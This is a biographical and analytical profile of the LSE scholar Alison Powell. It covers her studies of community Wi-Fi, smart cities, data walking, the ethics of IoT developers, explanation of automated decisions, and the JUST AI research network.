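# Alison Powell: community Wi-Fi, technology ethics and the JUST AI network

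## Who is Alison Powell, and how did research on community Wi-Fi lead to technology ethics?

Alison Powell is a communications scholar at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) who studies how people's values influence the technology they build, and how that technology affects the people who live with it. Powell is an Associate Professor in the Department of Media and Communications and directs its MSc in Media and Communications (Data and Society). Powell first studied volunteers who set up free wireless internet in Montreal, then moved on to smart cities, the developers of connected devices and, most recently, technology in health care. From 2019 to 2023, Powell directed JUST AI (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI), a British research network on data and AI ethics.

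### Career

Powell has a first degree in Canadian literature and worked in film and television, producing new media, before turning to research. Powell then completed an MA at Toronto Metropolitan University and, in 2008, a PhD in communication studies at Concordia University in Montreal. A fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council paid for postdoctoral work at the Oxford Internet Institute. Powell joined LSE in 2010 in the junior post of LSE Fellow, according to the LSE staff profile, which also gives the earlier steps.

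By February 2016 Powell was an Assistant Professor and ran the new master's programme, according to the author's note in *Five minutes with Alison Powell on data and society* (Powell, 2016). Powell became an Associate Professor between November 2018, when a published biography still gave the older title, and February 2022, when Tilburg University's *TILT seminar* notice used the new one.

### Free Wi-Fi in Montreal

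A community wireless network is a local Wi-Fi network that volunteers build and run to give the public internet access. These groups appeared in the early 2000s, when radio equipment had become cheap but internet connections were often still expensive. Powell followed one of them, Île Sans Fil ("wireless island") in Montreal, from 2004 to 2007. In *WiFi publics*, Powell (2008) describes first meeting its members over beer in a co-op bar, when a small arts grant was funding the project. Three years later, the group had 150 hotspots and over 40,000 registered users, and more than 100 people had volunteered.

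Participating cafés and community centres supplied their own broadband connections. Volunteers turned an ordinary Wi-Fi device into a network node by installing WiFiDog, open-source software that members of the group had written. Anyone within range could then go online for free, but had to sign in and saw a "portal page" specific to that hotspot on the way. The page showed a news feed, photographs tagged with the hotspot's name on Flickr, and a list of everyone logged in there at the time, with links to their profiles. The designers also tried to give each venue its own music library.

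All this served a social purpose. Montreal already had good broadband at reasonable prices, so the volunteers cared less about providing access than about what people might do once they were connected. They told Powell that they wanted to "get people out of their basements". The page would show people the name of a stranger at the next table, whom they might then talk to. The group tried to live by the same ideas. It made decisions by consensus, encouraged members to "adopt" a hotspot and look after it, and met every two weeks at one of the venues, where people tested the connection while they talked.

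Powell wanted to know whether a network like this made communication in the city more democratic, and for whom. Powell used participant observation, in which the researcher joins the group under study, and went to volunteer and board meetings and wrote to the mailing list, openly as both a member and a researcher. Ten core members gave long interviews in 2004 and again in 2007, and the leaders of four Canadian networks gave shorter ones in 2006. Powell also interviewed about twenty of the network's users and ran two surveys. A paper questionnaire in 2004 drew only 56 responses, mostly from volunteers. An online survey, which Powell designed with Laura Forlano of Columbia University and advertised on the portal pages, drew 370 responses between January and April 2006.

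Powell organises her results around two ideas from social theory. A *public*, a term she takes from Michael Warner, is a group of people, including strangers, who come together by speaking and writing to one another. The anthropologist Christopher Kelty added the idea of a *recursive* public, whose members build and argue over the means by which they associate, as internet engineers do when they debate the internet's standards online. Powell found a recursive public among the volunteers and named it the "geek-public". Writing code, fixing hotspots and debating Wi-Fi gave its members a shared identity and more places to meet. The "community-public" was meant to consist of local people who would use the portal pages to discuss local life.

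That second public hardly formed. The users Powell interviewed mostly wanted a free connection. They knew that a community group ran the network, but none had attended a meeting. Many preferred to be anonymous and found the sign-in annoying, and some objected to showing personal details to strangers. They saw the portal page as an obstacle to reaching their email. One man counted the names on the list of logged-in users, a feature meant to bring people together, to judge how much bandwidth was left, and he avoided places where the list was long. Wi-Fi signals also pass through walls, and an earlier study Powell worked on suggested that a significant number of users were connecting from neighbouring offices and homes and never entered the café.

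The volunteers had hoped for what the theorists Andrew Feenberg and Maria Bakardjieva call democratic rationalization, in which users change a technology that shuts people out or concentrates power. But Powell found that most of the geeks were white men under 40 with higher education. The users were similar in age and education, with 48 per cent of survey respondents between 25 and 34 and 67 per cent holding at least a bachelor's degree. People outside the technical core had trouble getting in. A former member of the group's administrative council told Powell that those with artistic projects "were always outsiders", while installing hotspots had come to resemble a production line. Powell concluded that building technology for social ends does not necessarily promote greater democracy, and that it may mainly strengthen the people who build it.

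The survey reached people through a page that many users wanted to skip, so its respondents were probably more engaged than most, and about twenty short interviews cannot represent 40,000 accounts. Still, an engaged sample should have made the community-public look stronger than it was. Powell also belonged to the group and admired it, which makes her unflattering result easier to believe. The portal's failure as a meeting place is well supported for Montreal, but this does not establish whether other networks failed in the same way. Powell (2012) is more guarded about the community-public in *WiFi publics*, a revised version of the study, describing it as something that proponents *imagine* local access will create.

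Île Sans Fil did change Montreal in one respect, by all but eliminating the market for paid Wi-Fi in public places. In November 2007, members presented a partnership with the city government. The city proposed to pay for a full-time employee to manage the volunteers in return for an expansion to 400 hotspots, some in parks and squares. Powell saw the plan as primarily supporting the geek-public, with wider access for everyone else presumed to follow.

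### When the city runs the network

Powell and Leslie Regan Shade, another Canadian communications scholar, compared volunteer-run and municipal Wi-Fi projects while the fieldwork was still under way. In *Going Wi-Fi in Canada*, Powell and Shade (2006) found that urban community Wi-Fi was still at an early stage and depended on dedicated volunteers. They returned to the comparison in a chapter of *Connecting Canadians* (Clement, Gurstein and colleagues, 2012), a collection of research on community networks. By then many projects were established, but neither cities nor volunteer groups had a dependable way to pay for them.

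Fredericton, a provincial capital of about 50,000 people in eastern Canada, was the main municipal case. The city government built the Fred-eZone on a fibre-optic network it already owned. Powell interviewed the designers and local leaders there during a month of fieldwork in 2007. *Metaphors, models and communicative spaces* (Powell, 2011) compares the results with those from Montreal. Fredericton wanted to brand itself a "Smart Community" and had no specific social goals for the Fred-eZone, which stopped expanding in about 2006.

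The two organisations were very different, but they had chosen similar technology. When wireless activists of the time spoke of a "wireless commons", they had in mind mesh networks, in which every device passes on traffic for the others and no central point is in control. Montreal and Fredericton both relied on hotspots, which share one internet connection among the people nearby, so each additional user leaves less for the rest. Hotspots did not provide the equality that the term "commons" implied, and Powell compares them to miniature broadcasters.

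Powell's larger complaint is that the designers in both cities assumed, even where volunteers were in control, that putting new technology into urban space would by itself make communication more democratic. This criticism seems fair to Montreal, where the group had set itself a social mission. It is less obviously fair to Fredericton, which had promised its residents connectivity and a better image for the town, and which Powell chose to judge by a democratic standard. Her comparison does distinguish who owns a network from who has a say in what it is for, which advocates tended to treat as the same question.

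### Undoing Optimization

The "smart" label that Fredericton wanted later became a policy programme. A smart city uses networks, data and sensors to run its services. In *Undoing optimization*, Powell (2021) examines what governments, planners and activists expect these systems to do for urban life. The book extends the Wi-Fi studies' concern from one group of builders to whole cities. Powell argues that every such system comes with an idea of the good citizen that limits what people can ask for.

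In a summary for an LSE blog, Powell describes the pictures as layers that built up over time. Policy in the late 1990s favoured a "networked citizen", who was both connected and a customer for internet access. The following years added the citizen who supplies data, for example by using a transport app, and then one who works with sensors to monitor the city. At each stage, some people used the technology for other purposes. Members of community wireless networks, for example, made a political project out of access. *Technology and civic engagement*, Fairbairn's account of the book's launch, reports two more of Powell's cases: Freifunk in Berlin, where residents learned to link their apartment buildings by radio, and a network in Athens whose members shared files and chatted almost entirely separately from the internet.

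Powell uses "optimization" to mean using data to streamline services. The objection is that the ideal citizen becomes someone who supplies data, while decisions shift towards whatever is easy to decide with the data available. Websites where residents report faults such as potholes produce tidy records, but the long-term value of a library or community centre is much harder to measure. Powell warns that routinely auditing by numbers can help justify cutting funding for such places.

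A pilot project in Bristol shows the difficulty. Residents were worried about damp in their homes, so the project put sensors in some of them and combined the readings with data from the local council. It aimed to create a commons, a shared pool of data that residents could use on problems they had defined themselves. But people disagreed about what the readings meant, and some wanted to start businesses around the sensors. The council struggled to act on the information in the homes it owned because it no longer employed a damp inspector.

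Powell calls such trouble "friction", a term from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, and thinks that cities should pay attention to it instead of engineering it away. In Bristol, the friction revealed a gap in staffing. The story could also support a more favourable view of data, since the sensors helped to reveal that gap, and Powell grants that a data commons can help to identify what is at stake. The case best supports the modest claim that measurement achieves little where nobody has the job of responding to it. Powell's broader thesis about citizenship is an interpretation based on cases like this one, and a single pilot could not settle it.

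As a remedy, Powell proposes a right to "minimum viable datafication", under which designers would make services that collect less data and remain workable over time and in different settings. A project at Spitalfields City Farm in London illustrates the attitude behind it. Researchers from Queen Mary University of London gathered sensor readings on growing conditions and stories from the "seed guardians" who tended the plants. Many of the plants, like their growers, had origins abroad. The readings were full of gaps and sometimes wrong, and the stories held most of the knowledge. The team put both into a seed library from which visitors can borrow. Powell's proposal is easier to picture on a farm than in a hospital or a transport system, where collecting too little data also causes problems. It also leaves open who would decide the minimum.

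### Data walking

Powell also looked for a way to let people without technical training examine such systems themselves, and developed data walking, in which a small group goes out into the street to look for data and discuss what they find. It started as a classroom exercise. In *Alison Powell on Data Walking*, an interview with Masson and van Es (2018), Powell explains that students were meant to notice what they were doing when they turned an observation into data and interpreted it at the same time.

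A walk begins indoors, or on a street corner, with a conversation about what "data" means. The participants choose a matter of concern, such as surveillance, discrimination or urban design, and divide into teams of four or five. Each person takes one of five roles:

- The navigator chooses the path.
- The photographer captures evidence of data, as the group has defined it.
- The map-maker records the route and the important things along it.
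- The note-taker writes down observations of the place.
- The collector brings back a significant object.

The team then walks for about 45 minutes, following the navigator. Afterwards the groups meet and each tells the story of its walk, which requires its members to combine five partial records into one account. If there is time, they also make something from the material.

A session in Cambridge on 7 October 2015 followed much the same plan. According to the notice for C2D3's *What is Big Data?* (2015), Powell and Alex Taylor of Microsoft Research would meet participants near the railway station at two o'clock, set off at half past for an hour's walk, and hold a discussion when they returned. The neighbourhood included a street whose residents were already part of a Microsoft Research project on data.

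*Walking as method in data studies* (Wieringa and van Es, 2018) traces Powell's practice to the "walkshops" that Adam Greenfield and Nurri Kim held from 2010, in which people searched a marked-out part of a city for signs of digital networks. The division into roles comes from Forlano, Powell's partner in the Montreal survey, who had devised a form of rapid group fieldwork called flashmob ethnography.

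Powell told Masson and van Es that on every walk some participants photographed the dull hardware of surveillance: ceiling cameras, gates with passcodes, and ticket barriers that read a chip in the traveller's card. Powell acknowledges that this points to a limit of the method, since digital data are hard to see and walkers mostly find their physical traces. Walkers can't tell from a camera on a wall who keeps the footage or what they do with it. Powell responds that the knowledge comes from observing and retelling together, and that no participant's expertise should outrank another's.

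Other people have taken the method to an open-data conference in Accra, classrooms in Texas and research partnerships in Vancouver and Seattle. In Rotterdam, the sociologist Liesbet van Zoonen and colleagues adapted it for city employees, with a fixed route and prepared questions. In *Data Walking for Critical Data Studies*, Masson, van Es and Wieringa (2020) compared these and other versions and judged Powell's one of the two best suited to the critical study of data, because participants set their own concerns and reflect on their own part in producing knowledge. However, they compared designs and teaching aims, so they could not show whether people think differently about data a month after a walk.

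### Ethics in practice

Ethics in practice is the study of how people handle ethical questions while making technology, rather than of the principles they publish. Researchers examine the work, including the meetings, compromises and default settings, and ask whose interests the makers considered and whose they overlooked.

The sign-in page at Île Sans Fil is a good example of what technology ethics covers, although Powell was writing about democracy in 2008 and did not present the Montreal study as ethics. The group's stated vision was to empower individuals and foster a sense of community. To pursue it, the volunteers had to decide whether a person who wanted to check email in a café should first appear by name on a public list. They chose the list, but many of the people they hoped to serve would have preferred to be left alone. Powell later studied similar everyday design decisions among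 makers of internet-connected devices in a European Union project called VIRT-EU.

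## What did Powell's studies of developers and automated decisions find?

VIRT-EU (Values and Ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in Europe) ran from January 2017 to December 2019. It studied developers working on the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of everyday objects, such as watches or thermostats, that collect data and connect to the internet. According to LSE's *Values and Ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in Europe*, the partners wanted to learn how developers make ethical choices about code, hardware and data, and then build tools to help them.

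The project's *Final Report* (Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of six partners, coordinated by Irina Shklovski of the IT University of Copenhagen. The IT University and LSE did the fieldwork, Uppsala University analysed social media, and the Politecnico di Torino did the legal research. The Copenhagen Institute of Interaction Design led the design of the tools. The Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, worked on policy and tested the legal questionnaire on outsiders.

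Powell led the LSE team, with Funda Ustek-Spilda as research officer and Sebastián Lehuedé as research assistant. Selena Nemorin worked with them in 2017 and had moved to University College London by the time the team's main paper appeared.

### Three positions on ethics

That paper, *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, 2019), is a study of ethics in practice. The researchers chose start-ups because large companies had already published principles and set up advisory boards, with doubtful results. Start-ups have few staff and little legal help, and most are generally expected to fail within two years of launch.

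The fieldwork involved more than 100 visits over two years, with start-ups based in London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade. The researchers attended meetups and product showcases, interviewed developers, ran design workshops and followed an accelerator, a programme that trains new companies and helps them find investors. They then sorted the material by theme in three rounds. In the first, they looked for the ways people expressed ethics, and in the second, for where those people stood in their social world. In the third, they added material from 2018 and identified three "action positions", which describe what developers felt able to do about an ethical problem.

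Developers in the *Disengaged* position concentrated on keeping their companies in business and saw little use for ethics beyond obeying the law. A co-founder of a connected sportswear company said ethics interested her, but "investors do not care about ethics, they care about actual products". Her company was trying to raise enough money to last until its next investment round.

A *Pragmatist* took up ethics where it served the business, for instance by winning customers' trust or limiting legal liability. "John" was chief executive of Company X, which provided solar-powered batteries so that poor people in rural areas could keep their phones running. The company's website promised to close the digital divide and cited the United Nations' development goals. John told the researchers that he had looked for a dense rural population, found it in India, and started the business to make money,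 with helping poor people as a by-product. He thought a company could be a charity or a business, but not both.

An *Idealist* wanted to build other values into products or change how the industry worked. "Marcus", a developer with over twenty years in technology and design, grew up on the German side of the border near Strasbourg. He could cross it freely and came to see borders as arbitrary. He wanted to redesign networks without central control so that people could decide what happened to their data. Other Idealists did not want their technology used in certain ways. The founder of a company making a wearable device for people with speech difficulties did not want the entertainment industry to use it, despite the likely income. The owner of a design studio in Amsterdam resisted adding facial recognition that clients thought was "cool". These choices are better evidence than Marcus's philosophy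 because they concern particular products.

The boundaries between the positions are loose. John denied having any ethical motive, so little except his company's marketing separates him from the Disengaged. Some developers also kept a steady job at a conventional company while joining "disruptive" groups elsewhere. The paper treats the positions as situations people find themselves in, and does not count how many developers were in each.

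### Investors and deadlines

Many of the developers thought ethics mattered but could not find a way to act on it. Disengagement was especially common among those who had taken money from venture capitalists or other private investors and felt short of time. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues therefore attributed it mainly to what the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre calls the social milieu, the setting in which people work out together what counts as acceptable conduct. One IoT group in London had held nearly 90 meetups in ten years, and only one had covered ethics. Shklovski and colleagues report that VIRT-EU presented its own research at that meetup.

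The best support for this explanation comes from a group of volunteers who wanted to create the Open IoT Mark, a label for devices that met standards on matters such as personal data and sustainable materials. The researchers went to five of the group's workshops over two years. Software developers, mostly white men, greatly outnumbered everyone else there and argued that businesses would ignore any principle they could not easily adopt. The group dropped principles that might hurt profits, preferred items that a company could tick off, and replaced its whole privacy section with principles from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. By the end of 2019 the mark was only a free online self-assessment, partly because the volunteers could not afford to run a certification scheme. Indifference to ethics is unlikely to explain this outcome, since the members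 had volunteered to write an ethical standard.

The Uppsala team's analysis of Twitter is consistent with this. Starting from 103 accounts that the fieldworkers considered important in European IoT, the team tested whether people who discussed ethics were more likely to follow one another. They were not. Living in the same area was the only factor that had an effect, and the effect was weak. However, following someone on Twitter is a limited measure of a working relationship. The interviews are also limited, because founders who accept venture capital may differ from those who avoid it, and the paper does not compare the same founders before and after they took investment.

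*Addressing ethical gaps in 'Technology for Good'* (Powell, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues, 2022) returns to the team's material, concentrating on start-ups that claim a social purpose. At one accelerator, a presenter listed some principles and told founders, "If your company doesn't have principles, you can fake the ones here." The programme trained them to pitch to investors but gave little help with ethical risks. Some founders had gone two years without pay, and others admired this as dedication, although people without savings can rarely start a company on those terms. At another event, women founders debated whether to play down their caring responsibilities, or even a visible pregnancy, so that investors would take them seriously.

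Powell and colleagues also criticise their earlier work. They write that the 2019 paper showed that developers had few positions open to them, but did not explain how the choice became so narrow. They add that opening conversations with questions about ethics pressed people to produce an ethical problem, and that some participants described past choices as ethical decisions only in hindsight.

Talk could mislead in the other direction too. A representative of a company that provided location services for logistics said that he had little to discuss, since the company complied with the GDPR. It then emerged that the company encrypted its clients' data and gave them full power over it, which he described as an advantage over Google. His words would place him among the Disengaged or the Pragmatists, but the product had a feature that Idealists were asking for. The three positions are therefore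 a better guide to how developers talk about ethics than to what they build. (The two papers also date the fieldwork differently, to 2016–2018 and 2017–2020, though each counts just over 100 visits.)

### Virtue, capabilities and care

VIRT-EU began with virtue ethics, which asks what a good person would do and what makes a human life go well. This approach suited the fieldwork because it treats people's own values as worth studying, while much of computer ethics looks only at consequences. But virtue ethics places most of the responsibility on the individual, and the researchers repeatedly met people who wanted to act well but lacked the time, money or authority to do so.

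The partners therefore added the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are able to do in their circumstances. This applies to developers in two ways, because they work under constraints and their designs constrain the people who use them. The third part was care ethics, for which the project drew on the political theorist Joan Tronto. Care ethics starts from the fact that people depend on one another, and examines who does the work of looking after others and whose point of view gets left out.

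The partners applied this combination in Bear & Co., a role-play they showed at festivals and conferences in 2018 and 2019. Players joined an imaginary company whose teddy bear played voice messages from parents who were away from home. They first stated their values, in keeping with virtue ethics, and then faced a series of dilemmas. Each dilemma came with stories from people whom a design team might forget, which introduced the ethics of care, and allowed only two answers, to imitate the limited freedom of a real employee. At the end of the "workday", each player got a receipt showing how well their decisions had matched their stated values.

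In the 2022 paper, Powell and colleagues apply the ideas of care and capability to whole organisations. One participant had proposed to "black-box" ethics early in a product's development by having software arrange for trees to be planted whenever the code reached certain levels, to make up for its energy use. The intention was good, but once this was set up, nobody would need to ask whether it still worked. For Powell and colleagues, care requires continuing attention, and a capable organisation can hear criticism and change in response.

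This account convincingly explains what each theory misses when used alone, but it is less helpful when the theories disagree. If a founder has no real power to refuse an investor and users are harmed as a result, the founder has an excuse under the capabilities approach but may not have one under care ethics, and the framework does not rank the two theories.

### PESIA and the Ethical Stack

Before building anything, the partners reviewed more than 70 existing ethics tools for designers and engineers. Few combined ethical questions with legal ones, and few could support a team from the first idea to the finished product. The tools generally did not address conflicts between values, or treated discussion as enough to settle them. They often did not address differences in power within a company.

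The Politecnico di Torino developed the Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA), a questionnaire that developers fill in about their own product. The legal team chose PESIA's values by analysing decisions by European courts and data protection authorities. One part covers privacy and follows the assessments companies already knew. The other presents short cases that raise social or ethical problems, with questions about each. PESIA sets no score above which a product counts as too risky, because there is no agreed way to measure ethical or social harm. Early readers found it too abstract and its language too technical, so the Open Rights Group simplified it and built a shorter online version.

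The Copenhagen designers made the Ethical Stack, a set of online and paper exercises for a team of at least three people in different jobs:

1. The team maps the product, including its materials, its setting and any outside companies involved.
2. Members state their values and connect them to parts of the map.
3. The system asks questions and points out contradictions. A team that has listed dignity as a value, for example, may also have answered that the device will monitor people in bathrooms.
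4. On paper, the team imagines that everyone in the world uses the product, and works out what would go well or badly.
5. The team compares possible changes and adds its decision to the map.

### Effect on products

The project's records contain no evidence that these tools changed any product. VIRT-EU had planned to measure their effect on developers, but dropped this after its mid-term review and put the resources into dissemination and software for researchers. Shklovski and colleagues instead report over 600 downloads a month for a network-analysis library, which is not evidence about ethics in start-ups. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary on the European Commission's research website, lists prototypes, workshop scripts and teaching materials, but no altered device.

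The user tests were small and their results were mixed. Six entrants in a design competition tried an early tool that helped teams agree on their values. They found it interesting but slow and hard to apply in practice, and did not expect it to help throughout development. In-person workshops went better than tools that people used by themselves. The partners acknowledged that their final versions were prototypes that needed more work. A later CORDIS article, *The ethics of designing smart devices*, calls the toolkit "the new standard" and reports that several partners were using it in new projects, which shows that its makers valued it but not whether companies did.

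If, as the fieldwork suggests, investors and deadlines keep developers from acting on their values, an exercise for the product team does not remove that obstacle. Shklovski answers in the same article that the tools give developers the language, structure and authority to start a conversation. This could help designers who, like many workshop participants, lack the words to raise an objection. It would do less for the sportswear founder, who already knew what her investors wanted.

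### Explaining automated decisions

While VIRT-EU studied the people who make technology, Powell also directed Understanding Automated Decisions, a smaller project on what users can find out about the technology. It was a collaboration with the design firm Projects by IF, funded by the Open Society Foundations. The partners distinguished transparency, which lets people see in detail how a system works, from explainability, which gives them good information about how it reached a particular decision.

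Their test case was Flock, a company that sold pay-as-you-go insurance for drones. Its algorithms calculated a price for each flight from the location, the weather and the pilot's experience, and the company wanted to make transparency a selling point. In a post for an LSE blog, Powell describes two prototype screens. One showed a quote with the factors behind it, above a scale of other quotes for the same place. A customer could click along the scale to see the factors and the price change together, and so check that Flock applied the same rules each time. The other gave a counterfactual explanation, showing how the price would have changed in other conditions.

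A public exhibition on the subject at LSE had its opening reception on 29 October 2018. LSE invited visitors to explore how automated systems work and consider who should be responsible for making them fair. Powell was struck by how interested people were in the finer points of explanation and how much their trust depended on context.

The best case for explanation is in the project's original plan. Expert audits of computer code can expose bias, but they leave most people dependent on the few who can read the results. LSE's *Understanding Automated Decisions* argues that accountability comes when people who use a service can object to what it does with their data. To object, they have to know what happened. Without understanding the code, a pilot who learns that Flock has recorded too few hours of flying can dispute the figure, and one who sees that wind has raised the price can fly on another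 day.

Flock was a favourable case, though, because it used a handful of familiar factors and the company wanted to be open. Powell and the designers also worked with a team at Google on federated learning, in which phones train a shared model while each keeps a local version that adapts to its owner, as a predictive keyboard does. They explored controls that let a user set limits or return to an earlier version of the model. The controls still did not show how the whole system was set up, because it changed constantly and each person's actions affected everyone else's model. Powell concluded that explanation "may not be sufficient for justice", and that in some settings the public might be better off without systems that are hard to explain.

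Powell (2021) takes the doubt further in *Explanations as governance*, which draws on work with algorithm designers. She argues that relying on explanation can create a "dangerous paradox". Experts feel reassured because they can give or receive explanations, and this makes it seem legitimate to depend even more on automated systems. Meanwhile, the responsibility for understanding a system's social setting and deciding what is in the public interest moves elsewhere.

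Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Gillis and Simons, writing about the GDPR, argue that the people in charge of an automated system should have to justify it, and that the kind of justification they owe should determine what they explain. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on governments' use of algorithms, finds that counterfactual explanations, which are meant to empower citizens, can leave them dependent on experts. It calls for explanations that help the public scrutinise the power behind a system and assign responsibility for it.

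Explanation is still needed despite these arguments, since nobody can contest a decision they know nothing about. But the Flock screens could settle very little. A customer could confirm that the company applied its rules consistently, but consistently applied rules can still be unfair. The customer would have to ask the people who run the company whether a pilot's location should affect the price at all, and would get an answer only if someone could require them to give one.

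## What was JUST AI, and what did it produce?

By the end of 2019, companies and public bodies had issued dozens of documents setting out high-level principles for ethical AI. Powell thought another list would achieve little. In the post introducing JUST AI, she argued that the attention to principles "squeezes out justice – social, economic or racial", along with questions about the common good. She proposed instead to study ethics in practice and how power affects it. The purpose was human flourishing, though she added that in a climate emergency the flourishing of other living things counts too.

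### What principles are good for

A good reply is that a principle gives people who disagree about much else a common standard, which lawmakers can turn into a duty. One of the GDPR's principles, for example, is that organisations should collect no more personal data than their purpose requires. An auditor can check whether a company complies, and a regulator can fine it if it does not. Someone harmed by an automated system can point to a written rule, but will find it much harder to hold anybody to a "practice".

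Powell took up part of this reply in *Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI* (2021), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research institute on data and AI that hosted the network. The philosopher John Tasioulas had named pluralism, procedures and participation as the "Three P's" of AI ethics, and Powell wanted to replace "procedures" with "practices". She asks who sets a procedure and who gets to say that someone failed to follow it. She also draws on the engineer and philosopher Ursula Franklin, who described "prescriptive" technologies as those that break work into fixed steps and minimise variation. Powell sees a similar narrowing when technology companies treat ethics as a matter of what powerful people "ought" to do.

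This argument works well against voluntary principles but less well against law. Powell's own research team had watched an accelerator tell start-up founders that they could fake their principles. Powerful people usually set legal procedures, but those procedures can bind them afterwards, and people with little power benefit most from rules they can appeal to.

In a later post, Powell warns that ethical questions can shrink into "tick-boxes of compliance", and mentions the downgrading of British students' exam results in 2020 and racialised policing in the United States. These cases show that harm continued while principles multiplied, but Powell doesn't show that principles pushed justice out.

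### Funding and team

The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, and the Ada Lovelace Institute set up the JUST AI network in 2019. The AHRC announced it on 5 February 2020, according to Research Professional News' *AHRC and Ada Lovelace Institute launch AI ethics network* (2020). Computer Weekly's *Research network for ethical AI launched in the UK* reported that the network would run for one year at first and connect researchers in fields such as philosophy, law and computer science with people who build or regulate AI. It lasted until 2023. Computer Weekly gave no total budget, and the only sum in the institute's announcements is the £40,000 that the AHRC provided for a set of fellowships.

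The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About JUST AI* lists a team of five: a director, two full-time researchers, a graduate assistant and a visiting postdoctoral fellow. Powell's colleagues at LSE included Louise Hickman, who studies disability and technology, and Imre Bard. LSE took over as host of the network in 2022.

Nearly all the published accounts of JUST AI come from Powell's team or from the organisations that funded and hosted it, and the trade press mostly repeated their statements. These accounts are good evidence of what the network planned and when it held its events, but much weaker evidence of whether it changed anyone's work.

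### Mapping the field

Before trying to change AI ethics research, the team wanted to find out who was doing it, which meant deciding what counted. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping AI and data ethics* explains that a narrow definition would leave out important work, while a broad one would include too much that was irrelevant. Many people who write about ethical problems never use the word "ethics", and the team suspected this was especially true of those outside the dominant traditions.

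The researchers therefore built their search gradually. They began with a small survey of people working on AI and data ethics in the UK, to learn what interested them, and added topics from a review of the literature. They then asked the research community to check and extend the list of keywords.

For an early version, they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for four phrases: "AI ethics", "data ethics", "data justice" and "responsible AI". They made two network diagrams from the results. One linked papers to their authors, so that a person who had published under two of the phrases would connect them. The other linked papers to their journals. The papers fell into largely separate clusters, connected by a handful of journals such as *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Earlier studies of computer ethics had found similar divisions between disciplines, which makes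 the result more credible.

The team later widened the search to thousands of papers, including preprints, and looked at authors' institutions and international collaborations as well as their keywords. The most interesting result concerned data justice, research that judges the use of data by its effects on social justice, beyond individual privacy or consent. For example, a city might have every resident's permission to use their data and still use it in a way that burdens the poorest neighbourhoods. Powell (2021) reports in *JUST AI* that the papers on data justice formed a small group barely connected to work on justice within AI ethics. Only a few authors linked the two. When the researchers read the papers in the smaller group, they found that even these authors had different histories and meanings of "justice" in mind.

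This finding changes Powell's original complaint somewhat. Scholars were writing about justice, but many worked separately from those writing about AI ethics. The wider study of ten years of publications also found ethical discussion in fields as different as bioethics, geography and English. Powell took this as a sign that the conversation was already much bigger than many people expected. If so, the problem was more that researchers did not work together than that principles had driven justice out of research.

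The maps rely on searches for phrases, so two scholars who study the same injustice using different terms can look unconnected. The maps link papers to their authors, but they do not show who has read whom, or whose ideas reached a government department or a software company. They also leave out activists and engineers who do not publish papers. A gap between two clusters is not necessarily a problem, since specialists often have good reasons to publish in different places.

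Powell and her colleagues knew that their maps were incomplete, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How we work* calls all such mappings "partial, biased and incomplete". In a conference abstract, *The JUST AI network*, Hickman, Powell and Bard (2023) write that "research makes a network appear, rather than describing one that exists". In this view, a map has a less usual purpose, which is to start conversations and find people at the edges of a field. That is a sensible use for a rough diagram, but JUST AI also used its early mapping as evidence of what was missing and a reason to spend money on it, and accuracy matters for that use.

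### The reflection prototype

For the other half of the method, the team invited people to add themselves to the map. In June 2021, during a week of public events, it launched an online tool called the reflection prototype. Users answered questions about their interests, background and involvement in data and AI. After a couple of minutes, the software drew a branching diagram, which the team called a "fingerprint", showing how the user's work related to other people's. An early version prompted users to think about things like how their funding affected what they published.

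The Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI reflection prototype* encouraged people to share a screenshot, compare it with others and join an online discussion group. Powell and Hickman also held a workshop in a courtyard at LSE, where participants used printed versions of the team's visual tools. The approach has much in common with data walking.

The team hoped to use the answers in its research on the history and diversity of the field. But the people who filled in the form were presumably already interested in the network, so the answers would have been better suited to discussion than to research. The project's accounts do not report how many people used the tool or whether any later worked together.

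### Racial justice fellowships

The early mapping had also suggested that the most-cited papers in British AI ethics were by white scholars and relied mainly on European and North American philosophy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Call for proposals* (2020) gave this as a reason to fund work on racial justice, though it did not explain how the team had classified the scholars. *Advancing data justice research and practice interim report* (2025), from a separate project, describes a similar "critical deficit" of non-Western values in data justice research, and names Ubuntu, Buddhism, Confucianism and Indigenous thought among the neglected traditions. Bringing data justice into AI ethics would therefore not have been enough to correct the imbalance.

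The call opened on 10 August 2020 and closed 20 days later. Applicants needed only a CV and a letter with a proposal of up to 500 words. They could live anywhere and did not need a degree or a university post. For the research projects, the selectors adopted criteria from a plan for dismantling systemic racism at the Oxford Internet Institute. The criteria gave credit for community work, mentoring and teaching, and for experience that the network lacked.

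This was a procedure, with written standards and a board to apply them, meant to make the selection fairer. Powell later listed the "anti-racist recruitment and assessment processes" among the project's achievements. Her objection to procedures is better read as applying to those that established institutions write for their own convenience.

The call drew 98 proposals, and the board chose four projects by five people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Announcing the four JUST AI AHRC-funded Fellowships to address racial justice* (2020) describes what they planned to do in six months, with £10,000 for each project:

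- Yasmine Boudiaf, a creative technologist, proposed an online "living document" on ethical ways to handle data, written with groups that had resisted having their data extracted.
- Sarah Chander, a digital-rights policy specialist, would identify the main racial justice issues in British policy on data and AI.
- Irene Fubara-Manuel, a researcher and artist, would work with participants on alternatives to the software that sorted applications for UK visas.
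- Erinma Ochu and Caroline Ward, who work together as Squirrel Nation, would re-enact the 1956 Dartmouth study, the summer project that gave AI its name.

Squirrel Nation's project is the easiest to trace from start to finish. Ochu and Ward formed a reading group to read important texts aloud and discuss them. They recorded the sessions and edited them into what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls a "ceremonial, multimedia piece". Repeating AI's founding event with different people illustrates what an article could only argue, that a small group chose the field's first questions and another group might have chosen others.

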